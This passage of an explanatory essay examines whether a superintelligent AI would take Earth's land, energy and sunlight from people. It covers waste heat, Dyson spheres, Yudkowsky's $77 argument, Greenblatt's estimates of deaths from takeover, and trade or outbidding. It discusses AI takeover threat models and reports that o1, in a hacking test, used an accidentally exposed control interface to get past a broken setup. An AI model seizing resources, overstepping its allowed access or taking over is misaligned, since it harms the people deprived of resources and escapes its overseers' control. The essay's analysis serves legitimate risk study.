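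An AI in a hurry would at first do the most damage by burning fossil fuels. Binder expects oil to run short once the economy has grown several times over, but says that coal and gas could power growth for much longer and that the real limit is their effect on the climate, which restrains growth only if somebody respects it. Five doublings of the economy take about five years with fossil fuels and about ten without them. So at today's level of technology, sparing the climate would delay an AI by years, although Christiano guesses that keeping the Earth livable would delay a superintelligence by something like a month.

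Better technology might not remove the temptation to burn fuel. A commenter on the essay *The Industrial Explosion* argues that self-copying factories can't double as fast on solar power as people assume, because making panels takes energy before the panels can supply any. If a panel takes a year to return the energy used to make it, panels can double only about every eight months, even if all their output goes into making more panels. This limit wouldn't matter at the speeds Binder calculates, but an AI with much faster factories could hit it and turn to fuel.

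People now put about 10 billion tonnes of carbon a year into the air from fossil fuels. At that rate, burning 5 trillion tonnes would take 500 years, but it would take only nine if emissions doubled every year. Naudé reports that burning that much would raise carbon dioxide from 425 parts per million to about 2,000 and warm the world by 4 to 10°C. People could still breathe the air, which would have about as much carbon dioxide as a crowded meeting room, but many of them could not grow food in that climate.

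Present-day AI contributes in the same way on a tiny scale. *AI Is Going to Kill Everyone You Love. The Surprise Is How* (Nolan, 2025) describes three gas plants that a utility is building to supply a Meta data centre in Louisiana. If gas plants supplied the data centre's full 2.3 gigawatts around the clock, they would emit about 8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or 0.02% of the world's emissions. People chose gas for that site. Binder's industrial explosion doesn't require a superintelligence either, so people racing each other could do this damage with obedient machines.

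### Heat without carbon

An AI that switched from fossil fuels to nuclear power would still warm the Earth, because practically all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. The amount is small today. In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2024) estimate it at about 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases people have added. Oxford's Environmental Change Institute reports a similar estimate for direct heat, about 3% of the current rate of warming.

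If energy use rose a hundredfold, waste heat would reach about 4 watts per square metre. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air has about the same effect on the Earth's energy balance. A simple formula gives the warming. The Earth absorbs about 238 watts of sunlight per square metre and has an average temperature of 288 kelvin (15°C). A warm body radiates energy in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so an extra *F* watts per square metre raises the temperature to

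T = 288 × (1 + F ÷ 238)^¼.

The table applies this to several levels of energy use. The third column gives the time to reach each level if energy use doubles every two years. The fourth uses the historical growth rate of 2.3% a year, and the last gives the warming at each level.

| Energy use | Waste heat (W/m²) | Years, doubling every two | Years, growing 2.3% a year | Warming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
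| 100 times today's | 4 | 13 | 200 | 1.2°C |
| 500 times today's | 20 | 18 | 270 | 5.9°C |
| 1,000 times today's | 40 | 20 | 300 | 11.4°C |

The formula leaves out feedbacks. Warm air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground. With feedbacks, climate scientists expect about 3°C from a doubling of carbon dioxide, so the figures in the last column are probably too low.

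Balbi and Lingam place danger thresholds near 6 and 12 degrees of warming, and energy use would roughly double between them. At the historical growth rate, people would have 30 years to react between the two thresholds, compared with two years in an industrial explosion.

The heat would harm some places earlier than others, because it is concentrated where the machines are. UCAR's *Anthropogenic Heat Flux* reports that heat released by human activity in 2005 averaged 0.028 watts per square metre worldwide, but 0.68 in western Europe. Direct heating would at least stop soon after the machines did, whereas carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries.

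Naudé takes the calculation much further and finds that a superintelligent economy growing 35% a year would boil the oceans in 26 years. The answer should be about 30 years, because Naudé assumes that energy use grows 0.9 times as fast as output, or 31.5% a year, but then divides by 35%. The method comes from the physicist Tom Murphy, who got about 400 years at the historical growth rate and stressed that this was not a prediction, according to UC San Diego. People would die long before the oceans boiled. Naudé notes that about six hours at a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C (hot air so humid that sweat no longer cools the body) is enough to kill.

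A superintelligence might limit its heat for its own sake. In *Waste-Heat and Economic Growth in the Very Long Run* (Curtis and Lugauer, 2025), waste heat damages production, and growth lasts only if somebody deals with the heat. But the amount of damage depends on whether people or machines do the work. Processors commonly run at 60°C or more, and robots don't get heatstroke. A machine economy would eventually have a reason to stop heating the planet, though possibly not until the planet was much too hot for people.

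Zhu and Zhu suggest that AI could also reduce waste heat by making human activity more efficient, for example by finding better routes for cargo ships. Calculating a ship's route does use far less energy than the route can save, but the savings can't exceed what people use now. Cutting human waste heat to zero would remove 0.04 watts per square metre, and an AI that used as much energy as humanity does now would add the same amount back.

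### When the energy comes from sunlight

Solar panels over dark ground, however, add almost no heat to the planet, because the ground would have turned the sunlight into heat anyway. If a data centre uses the electricity, that heat is just released in a different place. For this reason, Zhu and Zhu call computing on solar and wind power "thermodynamically safe."

Balbi and Lingam are more careful, because panels change how much light the Earth reflects. Suppose a square metre of desert receives 250 watts on average. Pale sand reflects about 35% of this and a panel about 10%, so the panel makes the Earth absorb an extra 62 watts. If the panel is 20% efficient, it delivers 50 watts of electricity. The planet therefore gains slightly more heat than the AI gains power. (The true figure is a little lower, because the air would have absorbed some of the reflected light on its way out.)

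That is still less than half the heat from a nuclear plant, which releases about 150 watts for every 50 watts of electricity. Farmland is darker than sand, so panels there would add only about half a watt of heat per watt of power, and panels on the sea would add almost none. Putting panels on desert instead of farmland would therefore do less harm to farming but warm the planet more. An AI could compensate by painting other surfaces white, but an indifferent AI would have no reason to.

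Land also limits solar power on Earth. At the desert farm's output per hectare, a hundredfold rise in energy use would need panels on 144 million square kilometres, which is nearly all the land there is. The AI could float some panels on the oceans, but if it relied on sunlight it would still compete with people for land. Nuclear power would need little land but would heat the planet. The AI could escape both limits by moving its industry into space, and how soon it could do that matters a great deal. Sending power down to Earth from collectors in orbit would not avoid the heating, because it would bring in sunlight that would otherwise have missed the planet.

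### Why need is the wrong question here

An AI has little need for crops or a mild climate, but it can still cause harm because it has a use for what they depend on. Crops need land that could hold solar panels. A mild climate depends on how fast the Earth sheds heat into space, and every machine on the planet adds to that heat.

Of these three resources, fresh water is the easiest for a superintelligence to replace. It could also use deserts instead of farmland for a decade or so of very fast growth. But machines that stay on Earth have no substitute for the planet's ability to shed heat.

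The comparison of costs also changes when the damage is a by-product, because the AI isn't trying to take anything. Let *a* be the extra cost of a cleaner method and *r*, as before, the expected loss from the human response. An indifferent AI uses the dirty method whenever *a* is greater than *r*. If people can't respond at all, it does so for even a tiny saving. Where the clean method costs only a little more, a small fine or a slight concern for people would be enough to prevent the damage.

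People are likely to respond late to warming because it builds up gradually and comes from many sources, which makes it harder to blame on anyone than a theft of copper. Governments have negotiated over carbon dioxide since the early 1990s, but emissions are higher now than they were then. In the table, warming from waste heat passes one degree only when industry uses a hundred times as much energy as today. An AI with that much industry would probably have little to fear from a utility cutting off its power or from miners going on strike.

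An AI that still needed human technicians would have to feed them, but it could do that without farmland. If indoor farms turned 1% of their electricity into food, feeding one person would take about 10 kilowatts. A million workers would take 10 gigawatts, or 0.3% of what the world's power stations now produce. Feeding everyone alive that way would take more than 20 times the world's current electricity output.

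## Sunlight and materials beyond Earth

An AI that moved its industry into space would stop competing with people for land, and its machines would no longer warm the Earth. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who led early work on the neural networks behind modern AI, has long predicted such a move. He writes in Scientific American's *Falling Walls* that space is hostile to people but friendly to suitable robots, and that it offers far more resources than the thin layer of life on Earth, which receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. He expects self-copying robot factories to spread from the asteroid belt through the galaxy within a few hundred thousand years.

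In *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence*, Schmidhuber (2024) predicts that AIs that set their own goals will go wherever most of the matter and energy is. He gives another reason for calm in BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that superintelligences should be mostly interested in each other, just as frogs are mostly interested in other frogs. He adds that people don't kill all the ants just because they are smarter than ants.

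In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, Schmidhuber says that AIs' goals will often partly conflict with ours, and that access to physical resources will help determine which AIs multiply. This weakens his case for calm, because if AIs compete for resources, one that leaves usable sunlight alone falls behind one that uses it. He also thinks some AIs will remain fascinated with life, but perhaps only until they fully understand it.

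### How much is out there

Sunlight leaves the Sun in all directions, and the Earth catches only what falls on its disc. For a planet of radius *R* at distance *d* from the Sun, the share is

πR² ÷ 4πd² = (R ÷ 2d)² = (6,370 km ÷ 300 million km)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or 4.5 parts in ten billion. The Sun gives off about 21 trillion times as much energy as people use, so human energy use would have to double about 44 times to match it. At one doubling every two years, that would take almost 90 years.

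An AI could capture nearly all of this light with a Dyson sphere. Discover's *Our Next Billion Years* estimates that a sphere the size of the Earth's orbit would have about 500 million times the Earth's surface area. Building one would require none of the Earth's rock. If an AI took Mercury apart and spread it over a sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun, it would have nearly eight kilograms of material per square metre, which is plenty for thin solar collectors.

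The Earth's share of rock and metal is much larger than its share of sunlight. Over 99% of the Solar System's mass is in the Sun, which is nearly all hydrogen and helium. About half of the solid material closer to the Sun than Jupiter is in the Earth, and the whole asteroid belt has only about 1/2,500 of the Earth's mass. People extract roughly 100 billion tonnes of material of all kinds a year. At that rate the belt would last 24 million years, but an AI with an insatiable demand for rock would eventually want the Earth too.

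### Gravity, mud and rain

People who expect machines to leave the Earth often add that it is a poor site for them. Moisture corrodes metal, mud and ice hinder robots, and anything leaving the planet must overcome its gravity. A solar panel in constant sunlight in space near the Earth receives about 1,360 watts per square metre, compared with an average of 250 in a desert.

Launches are expensive mainly because of the rockets, not the energy needed to escape the Earth's gravity. Lifting a kilogram completely out of that gravity takes about 17 kilowatt-hours, which costs less than $2 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A capable AI might make rockets much more cheaply.

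Earth also has advantages for machines. Air and water carry heat away from them, while a spacecraft can only radiate it. The atmosphere also blocks radiation that corrupts data. Hot water moving through rock concentrated much of the copper people mine, which never happened on small, dry asteroids. The biggest advantage for an AI in its early years is that all the factories are on Earth.

### Seventy-seven dollars

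Yudkowsky wrote *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* in reply to enthusiasts for fast AI development who say that superintelligences will leave the Earth alone because the Solar System is so large. He imagines people asking an AI to leave a hole in its Dyson sphere so that sunlight still reaches the Earth. This would cost the AI about 4.5 parts in ten billion of its income. Bernard Arnault, the luxury-goods billionaire, had about $170 billion at the time, and

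$170,000,000,000 × 4.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ ≈ $77.

Arnault could easily afford to give a stranger $77, but he would also have to want to. Yudkowsky adds that random generosity wouldn't be enough, because Arnault would run out of money after about two billion gifts of that size, and he could spend $77 on many more things than that.

This shows that abundance alone gives an AI no motive to spare anyone. A hole in the sphere leaves the AI slightly worse off, however large the Solar System is. Yudkowsky stresses that he means the comparison to refute only this one step in the case for safety.

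The conclusion that a superintelligence would take the sunlight needs two further assumptions, that its goal is insatiable and that it doesn't care about people at all. An AI with a satiable goal might never build a Dyson sphere, and one that cared about people would want to use some of its resources to keep them alive.

The $77 figure is also only a rough estimate of the loss. The Sun is much wider than the Earth, so a hole halfway between them would have to be about half as wide as the Sun to give people full daylight. Most of the light passing through it would miss the Earth. The hole would lose about 5.5 millionths of the Sun's output, equivalent to more than $900,000 of Arnault's fortune, unless other collectors farther out caught the stray light.

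Keeping people alive without a hole could take much less of the Sun's energy. Yudkowsky notes that human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts in total. Even with the inefficient indoor farms described earlier, feeding everyone would take about one part in five trillion of the Sun's output, equivalent to less than four cents of Arnault's fortune. People would be fed, but they would lose daylight, forests and most other life.

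Soares says the biosphere would freeze if an AI enclosed the Sun. Whether it would freeze depends on where the AI sends its waste heat. If a sphere inside the Earth's orbit radiated its heat evenly, the Earth would receive about as much energy as it does now. But nearly all of it would arrive as infrared light, which plants can't use to grow.

He also mentions that the AI might take the Sun apart. If the Sun supplied all the power, this would take roughly 20 million years or more, because lifting the Sun's matter out of its own gravity requires all the energy it gives off in that time. To do it faster, the AI would need another power source, such as its own fusion reactors.

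### Why expect an insatiable goal?

Yudkowsky's simplest reason for expecting AIs to want ever more energy is commercial. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, he argues, the company would consider it a failure and build another. Companies want systems that solve hard problems, and he thinks training for this produces minds that don't give up easily.

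His example is o1, a model that OpenAI tested in 2024 on a hacking exercise. The model had to break into a program and read hidden text, but a fault in the test setup kept the program from starting. o1 then searched the network and found a control interface that the testers had left exposed by mistake. It used this interface to start a new copy of the program with an instruction to print the hidden text.

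He also compares AIs with Stockfish, a chess program that contests every pawn without any human passion, as a result of its general search for winning moves. Someone could write a version that sometimes lets its opponent have a pawn, but it would not be simpler.

These examples are good evidence that an AI can be persistent, but they don't show that its goals are insatiable. Stockfish plays hard to win but never tries to get more computers, and o1 had no further use for the network once it had the text. An AI can pursue a limited goal very hard and then stop. But persistence can still lead an AI to seek more and more resources, as in Bostrom's example of an AI that keeps recounting its 32 paperclips.

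The commercial argument applies even if the AI doesn't want resources for itself. A company can always make a little more money with more computing, so an obedient AI that served the company would keep asking for energy. But the AI's owners could tell it to stop, and they need sunlight as much as anyone.

Yudkowsky argues that humanity has spread over most of the land, even though many individual people are easygoing, because somebody always wanted more. Likewise, one ambitious AI might be enough to enclose the Sun even if most were content with a few gigawatts. If there are 20 superintelligences and each independently has a 90% chance of being easygoing, the probability that all 20 are easygoing is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The contented AIs might restrain the ambitious one, but they may have little reason to do that for us.

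He gives two more technical reasons. A lazy AI might build a successor that isn't lazy, because that could take the least effort. And if training leaves an AI with a hundred different desires, at least one of them will probably have no built-in limit, which is enough to make the AI want all the energy it can get.

The claim about a hundred desires is hard to test on present systems, and it complicates his conclusion. One of those desires could be about people, whom the AI would know from its training and work. It is harder to be sure that an AI has no concern for humans when its goals are messier.

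### Would slight care be enough?

Christiano bases his answer to *But why would the AI kill us?* on this possibility. He estimates that killing people would gain an AI a trillionth to a billionth of its resources, so even a very weak preference about people would decide whether it killed them. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people willingly spend much more to protect the environment, or to show respect to gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

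Christiano thinks AIs might care slightly about the civilisation that created them because preferences form in messy ways. He could accept a 50% chance of such care, but not one as low as 10%. However, a slight wish to be rid of people would outweigh the value of their resources, just as slight care for them would.

Soares replies that he was discussing an AI with no concern for people. He believes that making an AI care about people even slightly, and keep caring as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as the whole problem of giving it good goals. He thinks an AI is moderately likely to care about something roughly like humans, but that it might then replace us with an imitation that suited it better, which he would count as killing us. He compares this to people preserving a wilderness but altering it so that the animals no longer suffer.

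A further objection is that an AI that gave people a billionth of its concern would not necessarily give them a billionth of its resources, just as a shopper who slightly prefers apples to pears may never buy a pear. Suppose the AI values each unit of energy spent on people at *w*, and each unit spent on its other projects at 1. If *w* is less than 1 and neither value falls as the AI spends more, it does best by spending nothing on people.

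The result is different if the AI cares whether people survive. Let *k* be the share of its resources needed to keep them alive, and let *w* now be the value it places on their survival, as a fraction of the value of everything else it could do. The AI spares people if *w* is greater than *k*. If *k* is one billionth, any *w* above one billionth is enough, but the AI has to value the survival of living people rather than imitations of them.

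A commenter on Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* describes a hypothetical AI that loses 1 point for each person it kills, gains 10 points for each star it gives to people, and gains 1,000 for each star it uses itself. Killing eight billion people would lose it as many points as it would gain from using eight million stars, so it would slow its expansion to spare them. But it would never give them a star. The commenter thinks there is only about a 1% chance that an AI would end up with preferences of this kind.

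### Greenblatt's estimates

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote those notes. He asks how many people would die if AIs with goals contrary to their developers' intentions seized effectively all power. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. He guesses that about half of the people alive would die on average, and that the chance of extinction would be about 25%.

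Greenblatt expects the largest share of deaths to come from industrial expansion. He thinks it about 85% likely that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. They might want this themselves, or they might expect a reward from someone who cared about humans, such as aliens they met later. But he sees a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough, so the chance that it exists and works is 0.85 × 0.8, or about 70%. He gives a 30% chance of a much stronger motive, worth more than a thousandth of the AIs' concern, which would help in some of the other cases. After these adjustments, he estimates a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

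The takeover itself could also kill many people, especially if the AIs were too weak to win without doing so. Where industry does not cause extinction, Greenblatt guesses that this would kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone. He adds a small allowance for AIs that actively want people dead. Altogether, he has a 25% chance of extinction and expects about 35% of people to die in the remaining cases, which gives

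0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51.

Greenblatt gives a reason to doubt that even an AI that cares slightly about humans and has plenty to spare would act on that concern. People and organisations hardly ever carry out extremely small priorities, even those that need few resources, because somebody has to remember them and do the work. He thinks AIs running a huge industrial expansion might be better at this but might still never get around to it.

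An AI with a weak motive to keep people alive also might not keep the Earth as it is. It could boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter. It could use even fewer resources by scanning their brains and running the copies on computers, which Greenblatt estimates might take a trillionth of its resources or less. He counts this as death if the people would object to it.

### Would people let it happen?

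John Clark Levin thinks Greenblatt puts too much weight on outcomes in which part of humanity dies. People who saw that the oceans were going to boil would resist desperately, and they would either stop the AI before it gained a decisive advantage or give it a reason to exterminate them. For billions to die as a by-product while the rest survived, the AI would need to care enough about people to disarm them without killing them, but not enough to keep its factories from killing billions.

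Levin compares this with airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, but about half of those that kill anyone kill everyone on board. He adds that hospitals and armies can limit losses for a long time, then fail suddenly and leave people unprotected. Overall, he estimates a 63% chance that a superintelligence kills less than 1% of people and a 29% chance that it kills everyone or leaves a few in something like a zoo. If an AI takes over, he expects about 89% of people to die.

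The objection is convincing for an early takeover, when people still have armies and control the power supply, but less so once an AI has complete control. Unlike anyone in a plane crash, a sufficiently powerful AI could choose how many people survive, for example by putting down a revolt without killing the rebels. Christiano guesses that an advanced AI civilisation could make people practically harmless using much less than a trillionth of its resources.

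Levin also questions whether a dangerous AI would weigh gains and losses this carefully. He says that when current AI systems defy people, they have often slipped into a delusional or malicious persona. An AI in that state might kill people even if this greatly harmed its own interests, so they would not be safe just because it could spare them while giving up little.

### What a month's delay would cost

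Because an AI would start on Earth, protecting people may mainly slow it down rather than deprive it of sunlight. It would have to limit its heat and pollution until it could move its industry elsewhere. Christiano guesses that this would take a month. Greenblatt's estimate is similar, with the delay probably shorter than a month and very likely less than a year.

A patient AI would lose almost nothing by waiting a month. Distant galaxies keep moving out of range, but the region an AI could ever reach shrinks by only about one part in five billion a year. A month's delay would put roughly one part in 60 billion of it out of reach.

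An AI that prefers results soon would lose much more from a delay. If it values an outcome 5% less for each year it has to wait, a month's delay loses it 0.4% of the value of everything it wants, more than 200 million times the patient AI's loss. Caring slightly about people would not outweigh that loss. Greenblatt notes that most kinds of impatience also make a takeover less likely, because the AI would care less about what came after the takeover and be more willing to accept a deal from people.

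Rivalry can have the same effect on a patient AI. Suppose two AIs have industries of equal size, and each will eventually get a share of the Solar System proportional to the size of its industry at some deadline. One waits a month to protect people while the other keeps growing. The table shows how their positions after that month depend on how fast industry doubles.

| Doubling time | Rival's size compared with the AI that waited | Share left for the AI that waited |
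|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.03 times | 49.3% |
| 1 year | 1.06 times | 48.6% |
| 1 month | 2 times | 33.3% |
| 1 week | 20 times | 4.7% |

Even with a doubling time of two years, the AI that waits loses more than 1% of what it would otherwise have had. If the larger AI could then defeat the smaller one, the AI that waited could lose everything. This is why Christiano worries more about rivalry between AIs than about a single indifferent AI that kills us for our resources.

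If both AIs waited, each would keep its half and lose only one part in 60 billion. People's safety might therefore depend on whether AIs can make agreements and check that the others keep them. In the discussion of Soares's essay, one commenter points out that AIs could agree to divide up everything, including the Earth, and leave humanity out of the negotiations. Another compares the AIs to colonial powers, which fought each other constantly but still conquered everyone else. An agreement would protect people only if at least one of the AIs cared enough to ask for that protection.

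### Computers in orbit

People have begun putting AI hardware into space, but only on a tiny scale. Google launched a prototype satellite on 1 October 2026 (Beals, 2026, *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit*). At the end of the month, *We've received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite* (Beals, 2026) announced the first AI response from one of Google's data-centre processors in orbit, a haiku. The satellite carries four of these processors but can run only one at a time, for about 20 minutes (The Vanguard USA, 2026, *Google's Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 on a TPU in orbit*). Its solar panels produce up to one kilowatt, about a millionth of the power that the computers at the Amazon site in New Carlisle can use.

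Several companies have much larger plans. On 25 November, the US government authorised SpaceX to launch up to one million data-centre satellites, according to Digital Journal's *U.S. clears SpaceX to launch up to 1 million orbital data-center satellites* (2026). Six days later, Nvidia announced a computing platform for them, which Wall (2026) describes in *The heart of Starmind*. Each satellite would have an average of 175 kilowatts for computing, so the full constellation would have 175 gigawatts, more than three times what the world's data centres used in 2025. Live Trading News' *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts* calls the plan "almost entirely unbuilt." The licence requires a first satellite by November 2033 and the whole constellation by November 2040.

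Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and has rockets and satellites to sell, is more optimistic. In February 2026, he predicted that within five years there would be more AI capacity in orbit than on the ground (Ma, 2026, *Musk predicts more AI capacity will be in orbit than on earth*).

Launch prices are the main obstacle to computing in orbit. Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space?* puts them at $1,500 to $2,900 per kilogram, and reports that Google thinks orbital computing could become feasible around 2035 if they fall to about $200. As a rough estimate, if a satellite weighs 20 kilograms for each kilowatt it supplies, launching one kilowatt costs $30,000 to $58,000 now. At $200 per kilogram it would cost $4,000, about the same as buying that power on the ground for five years at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour (about $4,400).

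Google's researchers estimate that SpaceX would have to fly its Starship rocket 1,800 times to bring costs down as quickly as it did with earlier rockets. A million satellites would weigh 3.5 million tonnes at 20 kilograms per kilowatt. If each Starship carried 100 tonnes, launching them would take about 35,000 flights, or nearly seven a day for 14 years.

Cooling adds to the weight. Saxena (2026) reports in *As Electorate Rejects Terrestrial Data Centers, Satellite Industry Considers Space Compute* that each megawatt of computing needs about 13,000 square feet (1,200 square metres) of panels to radiate its heat. Today, the same computing would cost far more in orbit than on the ground. Rockets are also scarce. One model failed in November and may not fly again for months, and SpaceX paused another model's launches from Florida in October to make room for Starship.

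### Made in space

Orbital data centres would compete less with people for electricity on the ground, but factories on Earth would still have to make their chips, panels and rockets. An AI would become independent of Earth's materials only once it could mine and manufacture in space. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 471*, summarises a paper by researchers in China and Europe that divides this work into six stages, from surveying a celestial body with telescopes and orbiting sensors to refining its materials and building with them.

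So far, robots have collected only small samples. In 2023, a NASA spacecraft brought back about 120 grams of material from the asteroid Bennu after a seven-year trip. The researchers Clark summarizes want better simulators for digging where there is hardly any gravity to hold a robot down. Few tests combine vacuum, radiation, extreme temperatures and clinging dust, and earlier missions provide very little data for training robots.

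Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, speculates that AI-run companies might be mining asteroids by 2033. A superintelligence might solve the problems involved in asteroid mining much faster than people would. But it would still have to build its first machines on Earth, test them and wait while they travelled, often for months or years.

### When the alternative arrives

An AI's need for sunlight beyond Earth depends almost entirely on its goal. The Sun provides far more than enough light for any satiable goal its makers are likely to have in mind, but an AI with an insatiable goal would use all of it.

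Space is therefore a good alternative to people's resources, but it becomes available late. Once an AI has self-copying factories there, it gains much less by taking more from the Earth, though by then it may already have taken a great deal.

Public opposition could speed up the move into space. Saxena reports that voters in ten US states backed restrictions on data centres on 3 November, and that satellite executives say this strengthens the case for computing in orbit. But a utility can't disconnect a satellite that makes its own power, and nobody on Earth could easily reach a factory in the asteroid belt.

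Even a very weak threat from people could matter to an AI, because their share of the sunlight is worth so little to it. If taking the light created a one-in-a-billion chance that people would destroy everything the AI had, the expected loss would be about twice the gain, and the AI would do better to leave the light alone. But if the AI thought people might build a rival AI whether or not they had sunlight, the same calculation could be a reason to kill them.

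## Trading with humans or outbidding them

If Earth's share of sunlight matters as little to an AI as $77 does to Bernard Arnault, perhaps people could buy it from the AI. Yudkowsky compares this to getting $77 from Arnault by selling him an Oreo. Even if the Oreo were worth $77 to Arnault, he would pay that much only if he couldn't get one for less. The economic principle of comparative advantage gives a reason to think people would always have something to sell, even if an AI were far better at making everything.

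### Hot dogs and buns

That reason is comparative advantage, which Yudkowsky illustrates with two imaginary countries in the essay on sunlight that MIRI published.

| | Time to make 10 hot dogs | Time to make 15 buns |
|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 hours | 4 hours |
| Sylvania | 10 hours | 10 hours |

Suppose Freedonia and Sylvania each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia needs 18 hours for the hot dogs and 8 for the buns, or 26 in total, and Sylvania needs 30 + 20 = 50. If Freedonia bakes 30 extra buns and trades them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs in 16 + 9 = 25 hours, and Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs in 45 hours. Both countries eat as much as before and work less.

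Making one hot dog takes a Sylvanian as long as baking one and a half buns, and takes a Freedonian as long as baking two and a quarter. Both sides save time by trading at any price between those two, such as Yudkowsky's price of two buns per hot dog.

This works however large the gap in skill is. If Freedonians became a thousand times faster at both jobs, the same trade would still save them time, but only 3.6 seconds instead of an hour. They might decide that's too little to justify arranging the trade.

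### When the land is worth more than the trade

The example compares trading with leaving each other alone. It doesn't consider what Freedonia could gain by taking Sylvania's land.

Suppose the Freedonians could use that land to produce in 12 hours the food that now takes them 26. Taking it would save them 14 hours each time, while trade saves them one. The Sylvanians could offer better terms to keep their land. If they can work at most 60 hours, they could make hot dogs for all 60, keep 30 hot dogs and trade the other 30 for 30 buns. The Freedonians would then only have to bake 60 buns, which would take 16 hours and save them 10. The Sylvanians would work more than if they had never traded, but they would still have their homes.

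The land is worth 14 hours to Freedonia, and the best deal the weaker side can offer is worth 10, so the deal keeps the peace only if conquest costs Freedonia the equivalent of at least four hours each time. Trade protects the weaker side as long as its surplus is worth more to the stronger side than its land, minus the cost of taking that land. Comparative advantage guarantees some gain from trade, but not one large enough to prevent conquest.

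Yudkowsky adds that the textbook arithmetic leaves out the cost of keeping workers alive. Workers need food, and growing food takes land. By the earlier calculation, solar panels on one person's share of cropland would produce 15 kilowatts, worth about $13,000 a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, before subtracting the cost of the panels. While there is empty desert to build on, an AI can get the same power without using cropland. Once good sites run short, the AI loses money by leaving cropland to anyone whose work is worth less to it than the power.

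### Smith's case for human jobs

The economics writer Noah Smith (2024) argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI became better than them at everything. He borrows a textbook example about a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary. The venture capitalist hires the secretary anyway, because there is only one of him and typing would take time away from making deals.

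Just as the investor is short of time, AI is short of computing power. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* makes the same comparison between people and AI. In an example from Smith, a gigaflop of computing could produce $1,000 of value in an hour-long doctor's appointment, while a human doctor would produce $200. But the same gigaflop could produce $2,000 doing electrical engineering. Using it as a doctor would waste $1,000, so the human should see the patient even though the AI is five times better at it.

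Readers objected that computing will become extremely cheap. Smith replies that more AI makes society richer, and a richer society wants more of what AI does best. Using AI for less valuable work therefore always means giving up more valuable work, however much AI there is.

That reply supports the claim that people will have useful work, but it doesn't show what they will earn. *Why I'm worried about job loss* points out that comparative advantage guarantees nothing about wages, the number of jobs or who receives the gains. In *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a response to Smith, Steve Newman says he thinks the principle relies on simplifying assumptions that break down far from the situations it was meant for.

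Smith makes an exception for energy, because his argument needs a limit that applies to AI but not to people, and both need energy. If AI's owners could turn any amount of energy into more computing, they might bid up energy prices until other people couldn't afford fuel, manufactured goods or food. In that case, he writes, "it could make economic sense to starve human beings" to get more AI. He gives two examples of markets sending a local resource to distant buyers. Agribusiness takes most of the Colorado River's water, which sometimes leaves nearby households short, and historians think that growing cash crops worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s.

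He doubts that AI will reach this point, because most governments would limit or tax its use of energy before letting their people starve. Bottlenecks other than energy must also be what limits computing now, since the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years while energy prices have barely changed.

Those bottlenecks are real, but a superintelligence is the kind of AI most likely to remove them. Once it could run the whole chain from quartz mine to data centre, energy would be one of the few limits left, and Smith's exception would apply. Smith gave the exception more weight when he reposted the essay two years later, writing that the real economic danger is AI taking too much land and energy, and calling for laws to limit data centres. His argument also assumes that people own the AI and receive its profits, which he says might stop being true.

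### Wages after the last task

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) reports that economic research by Restrepo and by Korinek and Suh finds that when machines can do every job, wages fall to the cost of the computing that replaces human work. Employers have no reason to pay a person more than the machine would cost.

Suppose a machine can do an accountant's job for $1 an hour in chips plus one kilowatt of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The accountant can then charge at most $1.10 an hour, or $2,200 for a year of 2,000 hours. If AI companies bid the price of electricity up to 30 cents, the machine costs $1.30 an hour, so she can charge that much and earn an extra $400 a year. But if her household uses one kilowatt around the clock, its electricity bill rises by about $1,750. The bill rises more than her income because her household uses electricity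 all day, while an employer would pay for the machine's electricity only during working hours.

A decade of rising wages may be weak evidence that human work will stay valuable. In Smith's summary of Korinek and Suh's model, human work stays highly valuable as long as some task still requires it, and wages drop suddenly, though not to zero, when machines take over the last task. In the model, shortages of land and energy could also push wages down in the long run, while new inventions could push them up.

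### Outbid within the law

People without wages can live on savings, shares or a pension, but an AI could still legally leave them without enough land or energy by outbidding them for both.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could be outbid for resources without any AI seizing power or even planning to. Markets now serve people because people have money, which most of them earn by working. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of income goes to labour. If machines do the work, that income goes to the machines' owners, and companies that insist on human workers and managers lose out to companies that don't.

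In the milder of two imagined outcomes, called relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable or even grow richer, but nearly all economic activity comes to serve purposes other than theirs. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is very rich. AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and suppliers stop making some necessities because selling to machines is more profitable. Other things, such as entertainment, might be almost free.

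When the supply of land is fixed, people could get richer and still end up with less of it. Suppose the economy doubles every year, as in Binder's estimate for a fully robotic one, while people's income grows by 25% a year, far faster than it ever has. If people and machines spend the same fraction of their income on land, people's share of the land shrinks every year.

| Years | Size of the economy | People's income | Land people can afford |
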